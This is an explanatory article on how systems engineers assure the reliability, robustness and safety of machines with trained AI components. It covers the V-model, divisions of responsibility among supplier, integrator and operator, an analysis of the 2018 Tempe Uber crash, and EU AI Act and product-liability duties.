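# Reliability, robustness and safety responsibilities of systems engineers when AI components are integrated

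## What changes when a system contains a component trained on data

An AI component is a part of a larger system. It consists of a trained model, which determines the component's behaviour, and the software and hardware that run the model. Examples include the software that finds pedestrians in a self-driving car's camera images and the software that looks for disease in X-ray images. Such components are built with machine learning (ML), which adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. The supplier develops and delivers the component. The integrator builds it into a vehicle, an aircraft or a control system and is responsible for the engineering of the whole system. The operator runs the finished system.

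The systems engineer works for the integrator and must judge from evidence whether the component may be used in the system. Engineers have long made this judgement about parts designed to a written specification. Much of the difficulty with a trained component arises because it has no such specification, or only part of one.

### How engineers build a safety-critical system

*SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering*, a chapter of NASA's engineering handbook, defines a system as a combination of elements, including people and procedures, that together produce a needed capability. The value a system adds beyond its parts comes mainly from how the parts connect. The systems engineer therefore works out how people will use the system, sets its boundaries, divides the requirements among the parts, defines the interfaces, compares designs and oversees the checking, but personally designs few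 of the parts.

In the V-model, engineers first break the system's requirements into requirements on subsystems, and those into requirements on smaller parts, until each part is something a team can build, buy or reuse. The team then checks each part against its own requirements, combines it with other parts, checks the assembly, and continues until the whole system is complete. Engineers draw this process as a V, with specification on the descending arm, construction at the bottom and checking on the rising arm.

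Verification checks whether a product meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it does its intended job in its intended setting. A brake that stops a vehicle within the specified distance passes verification, but it fails validation if that distance is too long for the road.

The US National Academies' consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) justifies this order of work on the grounds that an error costs far more to fix late in development than during requirements analysis. NASA illustrates this with a typical cost curve, on which a project has spent about 15 percent of its life-cycle cost during design but has already committed about 75 percent.

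For systems that can hurt people, engineers also analyse safety. They list the hazards, meaning the states of the system that can lead to harm. They estimate the risk of each, which combines how often harm would occur with how severe it would be, and add safeguards until the risk falls below a level that society tolerates. They turn the safeguards into safety requirements, design the system to meet them, verify and validate the result, and monitor the system in service. They often record this work in a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Standards also vary the rigour they require by integrity level. The National Academies suggest that, on the common scale from 1 to 4, traffic lights at a junction might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4.

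IEC 61508 is the general standard for this work, and sectors have developed their own standards from it, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Most of these standards deal with faults. ISO 21448, also for road vehicles, covers situations that a system can't handle even though nothing is broken, which matter a great deal for trained components.

Conventional practice has a very good record. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flight sectors, at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The practice depends on linking each hazard to a safeguard, each safeguard to a requirement, and each requirement to design and test. It also depends on precise language between companies. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, points out that different vendors in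 a supply chain rely on exact specifications at different stages of the V.

### Reliability, robustness and safety

Discussions of AI components often conflate reliability, robustness and safety. Reliability is the probability that something performs as required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of demands. Robustness is the degree to which performance holds when inputs or conditions differ from those used in development. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and is a property of a system in its setting rather than of a component alone.

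These meanings are close to those in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, which takes its definitions from the international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723. NIST defines robustness slightly more broadly, so that it includes part of safety: a robust system must also keep harm to people low in unexpected settings. The narrower meaning is more useful for an engineer who has to buy a component and build a safe machine around it.

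A system can remain unsafe even when one of its parts becomes more reliable. *Safety*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas before the pressure climbs too far improves safety more, even on a tank with thinner, less reliable walls. Accidents also happen when every part works exactly to its specification, because the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw or because someone uses the system outside the conditions its designers assumed.

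A model can also have high average accuracy without being robust. The chapter describes a model that recognises stop signs well until the image is slightly rotated, the light is poor or there is fog. Suppose every picture in a test shows a stop sign, and one in a hundred shows it in fog. A model that misses all the signs in fog and no others scores 99 percent, but a driver in fog could not rely on it.

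Researchers often write robustness as a formal condition that a model f must give the same output for a given input x and every input near it. That is, f(x′) = f(x) whenever d(x, x′) < ε, where d measures the distance between two inputs and ε sets the limit of "near". No useful model meets this condition for every x, because some inputs always lie beside the boundary between one answer and another. The harder problem is choosing d, which determines what the model is robust against. The National Academies note that a change in the weather often can't be described as a set of simple image changes. A proof about small pixel disturbances may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to fog. Even a good result under this condition is evidence only about the component's reliability, and doesn't show what the machine does after a wrong output.

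### Where a trained component does not fit

A specification for a brake can state a stopping distance for a given load and surface, but nobody has a comparable specification of when an array of pixels contains a person. The National Academies raise the same problem with a car in an image. In practice, the training examples serve as the specification. They can never cover every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an output between theirs. Some algorithms do not readily behave that way. During verification, the rising arm of the V, engineers therefore have no complete written requirement to check the component against. They test it with more examples instead, which are also incomplete.

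*Correctness, confidence, and context* reports the safety engineer Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. Koopman seems right that it breaks the V-model, but not quite right about why. Engineers already make probabilistic claims about hardware, and safety standards allow them. But for a trained component, engineers lack a firm account of the conditions under which the probability holds.

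Training data can also give a component behaviour that no one intended. One system built to tell bears from dogs relied mainly on snow in the background to identify bears. A missing or badly placed box around an object in a training image can also cause errors. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, complains that companies often collect training data as a by-product of ordinary business, far from the setting in which the system will work. In conventional development, a reviewer might catch such a mistake by reading the requirements, but here it is somewhere in a very large collection of images. The component may still pass its tests if the bears in the test images also appear against snow.

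Engineers also cannot check a trained component against its requirements by looking inside it. A large neural network has millions or billions of numerical parameters, and no single parameter implements a requirement, so a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it or inspect the network for gaps. This breaks the traceability that certification relies on. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a paper on automated driving, reports that all current standards stress traceability between specification, test results and safety indicators from the field, but that a comprehensive approach suited to AI does not yet exist. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that mirror physical systems, still lists as a research question how to keep requirements, architecture and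 component performance connected when failure modes depend on data.

The errors of a trained component cluster in particular conditions, such as rain, low light or an unusual posture. This is because training usually minimises the average error over all examples, and a learning algorithm can lower that average by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on data from a university hospital and then moved to a hospital with a different mix of patients. Cases that were rare become common, and the error rate rises although the system has not changed. An error rate therefore applies to a component under a particular mix of conditions, and it is of little use to the integrator unless the supplier also states that mix.

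Retraining is the usual remedy for such weaknesses, but its effects are harder to test than those of a change to ordinary software. With ordinary software, an engineer can often work out which modules a change affects and concentrate the new tests there, whereas retraining can change all the parameters at once. The National Academies warn that small changes to data, parameters or configuration can have very large effects on a system's behaviour. A new version that performs better in fog may perform worse in other conditions, so evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

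### A gap that better models alone do not close

The National Academies committee, funded by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reviewed what was known at the end of 2024 and considered only physical systems and physical harm. Its central finding is that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures. Frueh reports Dietterich's view that machine learning focuses on average-case accuracy, while safety engineering focuses on worst-case accuracy. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, while machine learning researchers want a model that works everywhere.

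The National Academies compare the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the accuracy figure, from a 2019 paper, counts correct labels on a benchmark of photographs, while the baseline is given without a unit, and failure rates in safety standards are usually per hour or per demand. Mislabeling one image also does not necessarily make the machine fail. Still, the gap is large. If the two rates are compared directly, even a classifier that erred once in a thousand images would miss the baseline by a factor of a million. The committee concludes that existing ML methods alone cannot close the gap, and that engineers must design systems that meet the target even though the trained component does not.

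It also proposes changes to each part of the V-model. On the descending arm, engineers would divide the operating domain (the stated conditions in which the system is to work) into scenarios and specify how much training data the component needs for each one and how that data must vary. At the bottom of the V, the component would learn to report calibrated uncertainty, so that predictions made with 99 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time. On the rising arm, a separate team would collect its own test data, measure errors in each scenario, and check whether the component relies on shortcuts like the snow behind the bears.

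Some of this is ordinary good practice applied to data, which an integrator can ask for now, but other parts do not yet exist in usable form. The National Academies list ten research gaps, including tools for specifying data, and call methods for evaluating a whole ML-enabled system in its real setting "largely a green field". They ask for a new engineering discipline that draws on both communities. They also concede that checks before release will miss some assumptions. For example, a detector of unfamiliar objects can be tested only on the unfamiliar objects that someone thought to include.

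Two parts of the committee's advice are in some tension. In one finding, the committee says developers must redesign ML components to maintain verified accuracy throughout the operating domain, but elsewhere it says such components will never be perfect and the design must allow for that. An engineer with a delivery date has more control over the design than over the component's accuracy. *Safety*, which approaches the problem from software engineering, also concludes that engineers should treat every trained model as an unreliable component and ask what happens when it is wrong.

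### An illustration: the yard tractor

In a hypothetical example, a company (the integrator) builds a driverless tractor that moves trailers around a freight yard where people also work on foot. It buys a camera-based person detector from a supplier, and the firm that runs the yard is the operator. When the detector reports a person in the tractor's path, the tractor brakes.

In this illustration, a person enters the tractor's path an average of once per 100 operating hours, and each entry counts as one encounter. The target is at most one collision with an undetected person per million operating hours.

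All the difficulties described above can arise in this yard. No document can list every way a person may look to the camera, such as crouching beside a wheel, half hidden by a trailer, or wearing a hood in the rain. The supplier may have trained the detector on city streets. The detector may miss people more often on wet winter evenings, and next spring's update may behave differently from the version the company tested. The target is set in collisions per hour of work for the whole tractor, while a supplier's test report may well count errors per image. The relationship between the two figures depends on how often the tractor encounters people, its speed, its brakes and any other safeguards in the yard, and the engineer has to decide how much the detector must contribute to meeting the target.

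## Who is responsible for what: supplier, integrator, operator and assessor

The safety of the yard tractor depends on the detector's supplier, the integrator and the operator, who controls who walks through the yard and how well it is lit. An assessor independent of the tractor's designers judges whether the safety evidence is good enough. If the detector misses people on wet winter evenings, the supplier could collect more images of those conditions, the integrator could make the tractor slower after dark, or the operator could add lights. Each company can reasonably expect another to deal with the problem, so it may go unaddressed unless they agree who is responsible.

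### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses, so two companies can sign the same agreement and mean different things by it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues distinguish four senses in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a 2025 white paper from the University of York that draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, which can be specific tasks, such as keeping patient records, or general obligations, such as a duty of care. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. Legal responsibility, or liability, means that a party may have to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. The York group interprets the fourth sense, moral responsibility, as answerability, which means that others can properly ask a person to justify something.

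Answerability is weaker than blame. If the supplier's engineers left crouching people out of the training images, they have to explain why, and the explanation may be a good one. Ryan and colleagues chose this reading partly because safety engineering relies on staff to report mistakes, including their own, and fear of blame discourages such reports. Some risk also remains in any system even after everyone has worked carefully, and it may be unfair to blame the developers for it.

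On this account, an AI component can be causally responsible for an accident but not answerable for it, because it has no agency. An investigation that ends with "the detector missed him" has found a cause but nobody who can explain it, so the systems engineer also has to identify the people who chose the data, set the requirement or accepted the test results.

### Where responsibility goes missing

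In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a result, it is difficult even in principle to determine who is responsible, so some people escape blame and others take blame they don't deserve. Training data adds many more contributors. Ryan and colleagues describe software that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will develop a complication within six months. In the patient records they examined, people from less deprived backgrounds outnumber those from more deprived ones by 20 to 1. About 15 percent of the values are missing for the more deprived group, against about 5 percent for the other. The predictions may well be worse for the more deprived patients. But the clinic staff kept those records to treat people, nobody was assigned to collect training data, and no single missed test made a noticeable difference.

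This is also a responsibility gap, where an AI system contributes to harm and it is difficult to hold anyone responsible for its behaviour. Gaps exist without AI too, but Ryan and colleagues say AI widens them because engineers struggle to ensure safe behaviour in a component they can't see into and to define its operating domain precisely. In the diabetes case, they narrow the gap by making the model's developer responsible for compensating for the missing data during training and disclosing any bias that remains. The developer did not cause the problem but has the skills to reduce it. An integrator can likewise assign a task with no obvious owner to whoever has the skills to do it.

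Blame can also fall on the person closest to an accident. Tom Lawton and colleagues, writing about medicine, call this person a "liability sink". A clinician may have to answer for the harm after following a wrong recommendation from an AI system or ignoring a right one, despite being unable to check how the software arrived at it. Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier used the phrase "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

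In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) accuse much current work on AI safety of the same shift, passing responsibility for safety to front-line developers and end users. They also warn against accepting a manufacturer's claim that a component rarely fails. They report that Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX 8. The subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, and nobody told the pilots. An integrator who accepts a person detector for a freight yard because it worked well on city streets would be making a similar argument.

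The philosopher Lauritz Munch and colleagues don't want to close every responsibility gap, because a gap can protect individuals from unfair blame, and handing a decision to a machine can relieve a person of a heavy burden. Ryan and colleagues reply that the purpose of closing gaps is to keep people out of positions where they could face unfair blame and to learn from mistakes, not to punish anyone.

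The two sides partly mean different things by responsibility. After some accidents, it may be true that everyone worked carefully and nobody deserves blame, and admitting this seems to harm no one. But if nobody has role responsibility for retesting the detector after an update, the test probably won't happen, and Munch's argument gives no reason to accept that gap.

### Writing the division down

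The usual tool is a responsibility matrix, often called RACI after its four entries. It lists tasks and marks who is responsible for doing each one, who is accountable for the result, who must be consulted and who must be informed. Ryan and colleagues find it too coarse for trained components. Its rows are large tasks, such as "prepare the safety case", and it can't represent the long chain of people and companies behind a model or help much in establishing liability. It also doesn't show how one party's work is affected when another party does a task badly.

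The car industry has a stronger way to divide responsibility between two companies. ISO 26262 requires a customer and a supplier who share the development of a safety-related part to make a development interface agreement. The agreement names a safety manager on each side, divides the safety activities and lists the documents each company must provide. An agreement for a trained component also needs terms that one for a brake would not. For example, the integrator needs the right to inspect the training data and advance notice of each retraining, and the supplier needs images from the field when the detector has missed someone.

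The York group proposes diagrams in which each statement has the form "actor A is responsible, in a given sense, for occurrence O". An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The diagrams also show which actors are subordinate to others and which resources, such as a database or a collision warning, one actor produces and another uses.

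The engineer draws the diagram twice, first showing the planned roles. For the second version, the engineer goes through the tasks and resources with a list of guidewords, such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient", which safety engineers already use to identify possible failures. Where a task fails, the engineer works out what the role responsibility becomes. For a person or a company it may become causal responsibility, answerability or liability, but for an AI system it can only become causal responsibility. In the simplest example, an AI system warns a safety driver of a pedestrian and the driver brakes. If the warning comes late and the driver then brakes too late, the AI system has contributed to the collision, but only the driver is answerable. The diagram therefore shows a possible liability sink before an accident happens.

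The table below illustrates one possible division of responsibility for the yard tractor. The runtime monitor is a separate element that checks the detector while the tractor is working, and the fallback is a simpler behaviour, such as stopping, that the monitor can trigger.

| Task | Who does it | Who checks | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select and label training data | Supplier's data team | Integrator's systems engineer | Supplier's chief engineer |
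| Define the operating domain | Integrator's systems engineer | Operator's site manager | Integrator's chief engineer |
| Analyse hazards | Integrator's safety engineer | Assessor | Integrator's chief engineer |
| Set requirements on the detector | Integrator's systems engineer | Integrator's safety engineer | Integrator's chief engineer |
| Test the detector alone | Supplier's test team | Integrator's systems engineer | Supplier's chief engineer |
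| Design the runtime monitor and fallback | Integrator's control engineers | Integrator's safety engineer | Integrator's chief engineer |
| Test the whole tractor in the yard | Integrator's test team | Assessor | Integrator's chief engineer |
| Maintain lighting, walkways and staff training | Operator's site manager | Integrator's safety engineer | Operator's director |
| Write the safety case and state the remaining risk | Integrator's safety engineer | Assessor | Integrator's managing director |
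| Evaluate a detector update | Integrator's systems engineer | Integrator's safety engineer | Integrator's chief engineer |
| Report incidents and near misses | Operator's site manager | Integrator's safety engineer | Operator's director |

Each row in this table has one signature, and nobody checks their own work. The assessor checks but never signs on a company's behalf, because an assessor who helped make the design decisions would later have to judge them.

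A table like this leaves out failures, which York's guidewords can help find. For example, "late" applies to the last row if the site manager passes on near misses only once a quarter. The systems engineer may then approve a second update without knowing that the first made the detector worse at detecting people in hoods, so the agreement needs a deadline for reports. The table gives no safety task to people who walk through the yard. They can't tell whether the detector has detected them, and a plan that relied on them to jump clear would make them the liability sink.

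### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own driving system. ATG developed the software, built it into the car and ran the test fleet, so it was supplier, integrator and operator at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

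The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. After that, its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplied the classifications.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
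| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Moving along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; braking suppressed for one second |
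| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Safety driver takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It was also not designed to allow for a pedestrian trying to cross away from a crossing. As in the situations that ISO 21448 covers, nothing was broken, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

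The braking design made matters worse. If avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or a sharper onset of braking than the design allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second. ATG added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the safety driver was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car would use the permitted braking if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would only sound an alarm and slow gently, because ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact.

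The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which ATG's system switched off whenever it was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These are Volvo's own figures and they assume ideal sensors, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research was consistent with them. After the crash, ATG changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority. These changes resolved an interface problem of the kind systems engineers ordinarily handle.

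The remaining safeguard was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In-car video shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

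She had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB regards such long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It faults ATG for not guarding against it. Until autumn 2017, ATG put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. ATG had cameras facing the drivers but rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

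ATG also had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had the safety manager's duties as well, but no experience in safety management. One consequence was that the software had no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks, although ATG taught its drivers to expect them and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. Part of the company evidently knew about the hazard, but nobody was responsible for turning it into a software requirement.

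Nobody outside the company acted as assessor either. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Arizona did not ask companies for an application if they tested with a person in the car, and ATG did not submit one.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB does not assign fault by ranking causes this way, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

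The legal consequences were very uneven. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test who bears civil liability in such cases. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. According to Fox News, her lawyers told the court that she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used while the programme played. The streaming records show what was playing, not what she was reading, so they can't settle this. Either way, she wasn't watching the road, but if her lawyers were right, one of the company's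 own work tools was distracting her.

### What York's model of the crash reveals

Ryan and colleagues drew both of their diagrams for Tempe. The first shows the planned roles. NHTSA oversees automated vehicle testing, and Uber is subordinate to it. Uber's tasks are to analyse risk, develop the driving system, train the safety driver and monitor her attention. It also has a general obligation to maintain a good safety culture. The driving system's task is to warn of a collision, and the safety driver's task is to watch and intervene.

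The second diagram uses the guidewords to link these tasks in a chain. Because the risk assessment was insufficient, the developers received inadequate safety requirements. The driving system built to those requirements warned the driver late, and the driver intervened late, after Uber had failed to monitor the driver's attention. The driving system has only causal responsibility. The driver and Uber are both answerable, but only the driver has an entry for criminal liability, on the grounds of endangerment.

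The diagram links the driver's tasks to an identifiable person but Uber's tasks only to the company, because the accident report names no individuals within it. Ryan and colleagues treat this as a case of many hands. They cite Carl Macrae's finding that staff were under pressure to deliver amid fears for the organisation's survival, and that the company discouraged them from raising safety concerns. An engineer who did an inadequate risk assessment might therefore have had some justification, but nobody outside the company could tell whom to ask.

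The term "liability sink" only partly describes Vasquez. She knew that the company prohibited phones and, according to the NTSB, she could have prevented the crash. She is answerable for that. But several omissions by other people had made her the last remaining safeguard, and she was the only person a court punished. Working out how much a design can rely on a human in that position is part of designing the whole system.

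Most of what the diagram contains was already in the NTSB's report, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they built it with knowledge of the accident. The method would be more useful before an accident, when an engineer could notice that the task "monitor the safety driver's attention" had no person's name beside it. Experts have commented encouragingly on the method, but the York group has not yet tried it on a real safety case. The method also still lacks criteria for deciding when a contribution to an accident makes someone answerable for it.

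## What the law assigns to each party

A responsibility matrix binds the companies that signed it, but a regulator or an injured person can still hold a company to duties it thought it had passed to someone else. The systems engineer therefore needs to know which duties a contract can transfer. Companies can generally agree who does a piece of work, what information they exchange and who repays whom after a claim. With one small exception, they can't choose who counts as the responsible party under the EU's AI Act. They also can't sign away an injured person's right to compensation under EU product liability law.

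### Who counts as the provider

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most duties for high-risk AI systems on the provider, the party that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider is often the integrator rather than the supplier that trained the model. The deployer, which uses the system, is usually the operator.

A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as analysing job applications, or because it is a safety component of a product that has its own EU safety law and needs an outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified the meaning of "safety component". The term covers software whose failure would endanger people, such as a person detector that triggers the brakes, but not software that only adds convenience or efficiency.

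Article 25 determines when the role of provider passes to another company. According to the current text, which the European Commission publishes in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
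- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The article lets the parties allocate the duties differently by contract only in the first case. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining that the provider planned and assessed may therefore fall outside the definition. A hospital that changes an alarm threshold on its own initiative may become the provider.

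A product manufacturer also counts as the provider of a high-risk system that is a safety component of its product if the system is placed on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name, or is put into service under that name later. This is the usual position of an integrator who buys a component and sells the finished machine under its own brand, and the article does not provide a way to avoid the role by contract. The rule covers only products under the laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices.

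When a modification or a new purpose makes someone else the provider, the original provider must still supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It is exempt only if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Before building on a product made for another purpose, an engineer should check its terms of use for such a restriction.

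### What the written agreement has to cover

Paragraph 4 of the article covers most component suppliers. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The July amendments allow fines for companies that breach this duty or the original provider's duty to help.

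The Act does not give a more detailed checklist, although the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) proposes what suppliers might provide. For accuracy and robustness, this includes average performance, how much it varies between contexts, what makes it deteriorate and how the supplier measured it. For a person detector, that would mean the miss rate on wet evenings as well as the overall average. In Schnurr's reading, the parties cannot waive the duty to cooperate, but they can agree on its scope and how to carry it out.

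Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the agreement, unless they publish a general-purpose model, meaning one that other companies can build into systems for many different tasks. An integrator who downloads a person detector under such a licence still has all the provider's duties, but may find that nobody is obliged to explain the detector's training data.

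Schnurr's main criticism is that real supply chains are more complex than the roles in the Act. A company might build a high-risk system on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model, and have no contract with OpenAI. An AI agent might call a web search service while it is running, and the search company may not know that its results feed a high-risk system. A written agreement with that company is hardly feasible, and the open-source exception probably doesn't help because free web services are not usually open-source.

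Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain of existing contracts. Each supplier would owe cooperation only to a provider it contracts with directly about the high-risk system, and would gather what it needs from its own suppliers. A supplier could rule out high-risk use in its terms, unless it had marketed the component for such use or knowingly accepted it. Providers could request only what they need for a specific legal duty, and could ask for more about components with a larger effect on the system's risk. Suppliers would publish general facts, share test results in confidence, and show the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. They would announce updates without being asked.

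This is more practical than a separate contract with every distant supplier, but the integrator bears the consequences if the chain breaks at any point. If the detector's supplier adapted another firm's model and never obtained its training records, it cannot pass them on. Schnurr concedes that Article 25 says little about these earlier links, and that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when it matters most. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the CERRE series, and large technology suppliers would benefit from limits on what customers can request. According to the paper, these companies bear no responsibility for its contents. The problem it describes is real, and the amendments adopted a month later did not solve it, because paragraph 4 still has no rule for suppliers further up the chain.

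### Dates, and the different treatment of machinery

The high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products. Legislators postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. If a type of system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same design are generally exempt. A significant change to the design ends that exemption, so components that suppliers often revise may lose it.

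The yard tractor would be outside most of this regime. The amendments moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. Road vehicles were already in Section B, so it makes little difference whether the tractor counts as a machine or a vehicle. As a result, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a machinery manufacturer in principle won't need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

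The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The European Union's amending regulation leaves Article 25 out of this list. Unless the Commission adds a similar provision, the tractor's integrator will have to negotiate for information that a medical device manufacturer can demand by law, and its bargaining position is best before it chooses a supplier.

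### Compensation for accidents in the EU

Regulators enforce the AI Act, but an injured person must seek compensation under a different law. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause to people, whether or not the manufacturers were at fault. Other claims under national law, such as breach of contract, remain available. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Directive now covers AI and other software. The detector and the tractor can therefore each be a defective product.

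The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* give 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a later correction moved the date by a day.

An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product and against the maker of a defective component. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* notes that several companies can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage, so the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them. The companies then settle their shares among themselves. A contract can govern how they do this but cannot limit what any of them owes the injured person. The Directive also lets an integrator waive its right to recover money from a supplier that is a very small software company, in which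 case the integrator may have to pay for the supplier's mistakes.

Few claimants could prove what went wrong inside a neural network. The Directive helps them with disclosure duties and with presumptions, which Freeman and colleagues summarise:

| What the claimant shows | What the court may presume |
|---|---|
| An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
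| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof remains excessively difficult for technical reasons despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

If the tractor drives into a person standing in plain view, the first presumption might be enough. The company can try to rebut a presumption, but it needs records of how it tested the exact version and settings in the machine.

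A manufacturer can remain liable after the sale for defects that arise while the product is under its control, including those caused by a failure to supply security and software updates. If someone else substantially alters the product outside that control and puts it back into use, that party becomes liable, except for damage from a part that the change did not affect. A substantial modification or update may also bring an older product under the new rules (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A tractor sold in 2025 could come under them after receiving a substantially different detector in 2027.

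Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, another twelve had prepared drafts, and the remaining twelve had published none. Of the states with drafts, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn.

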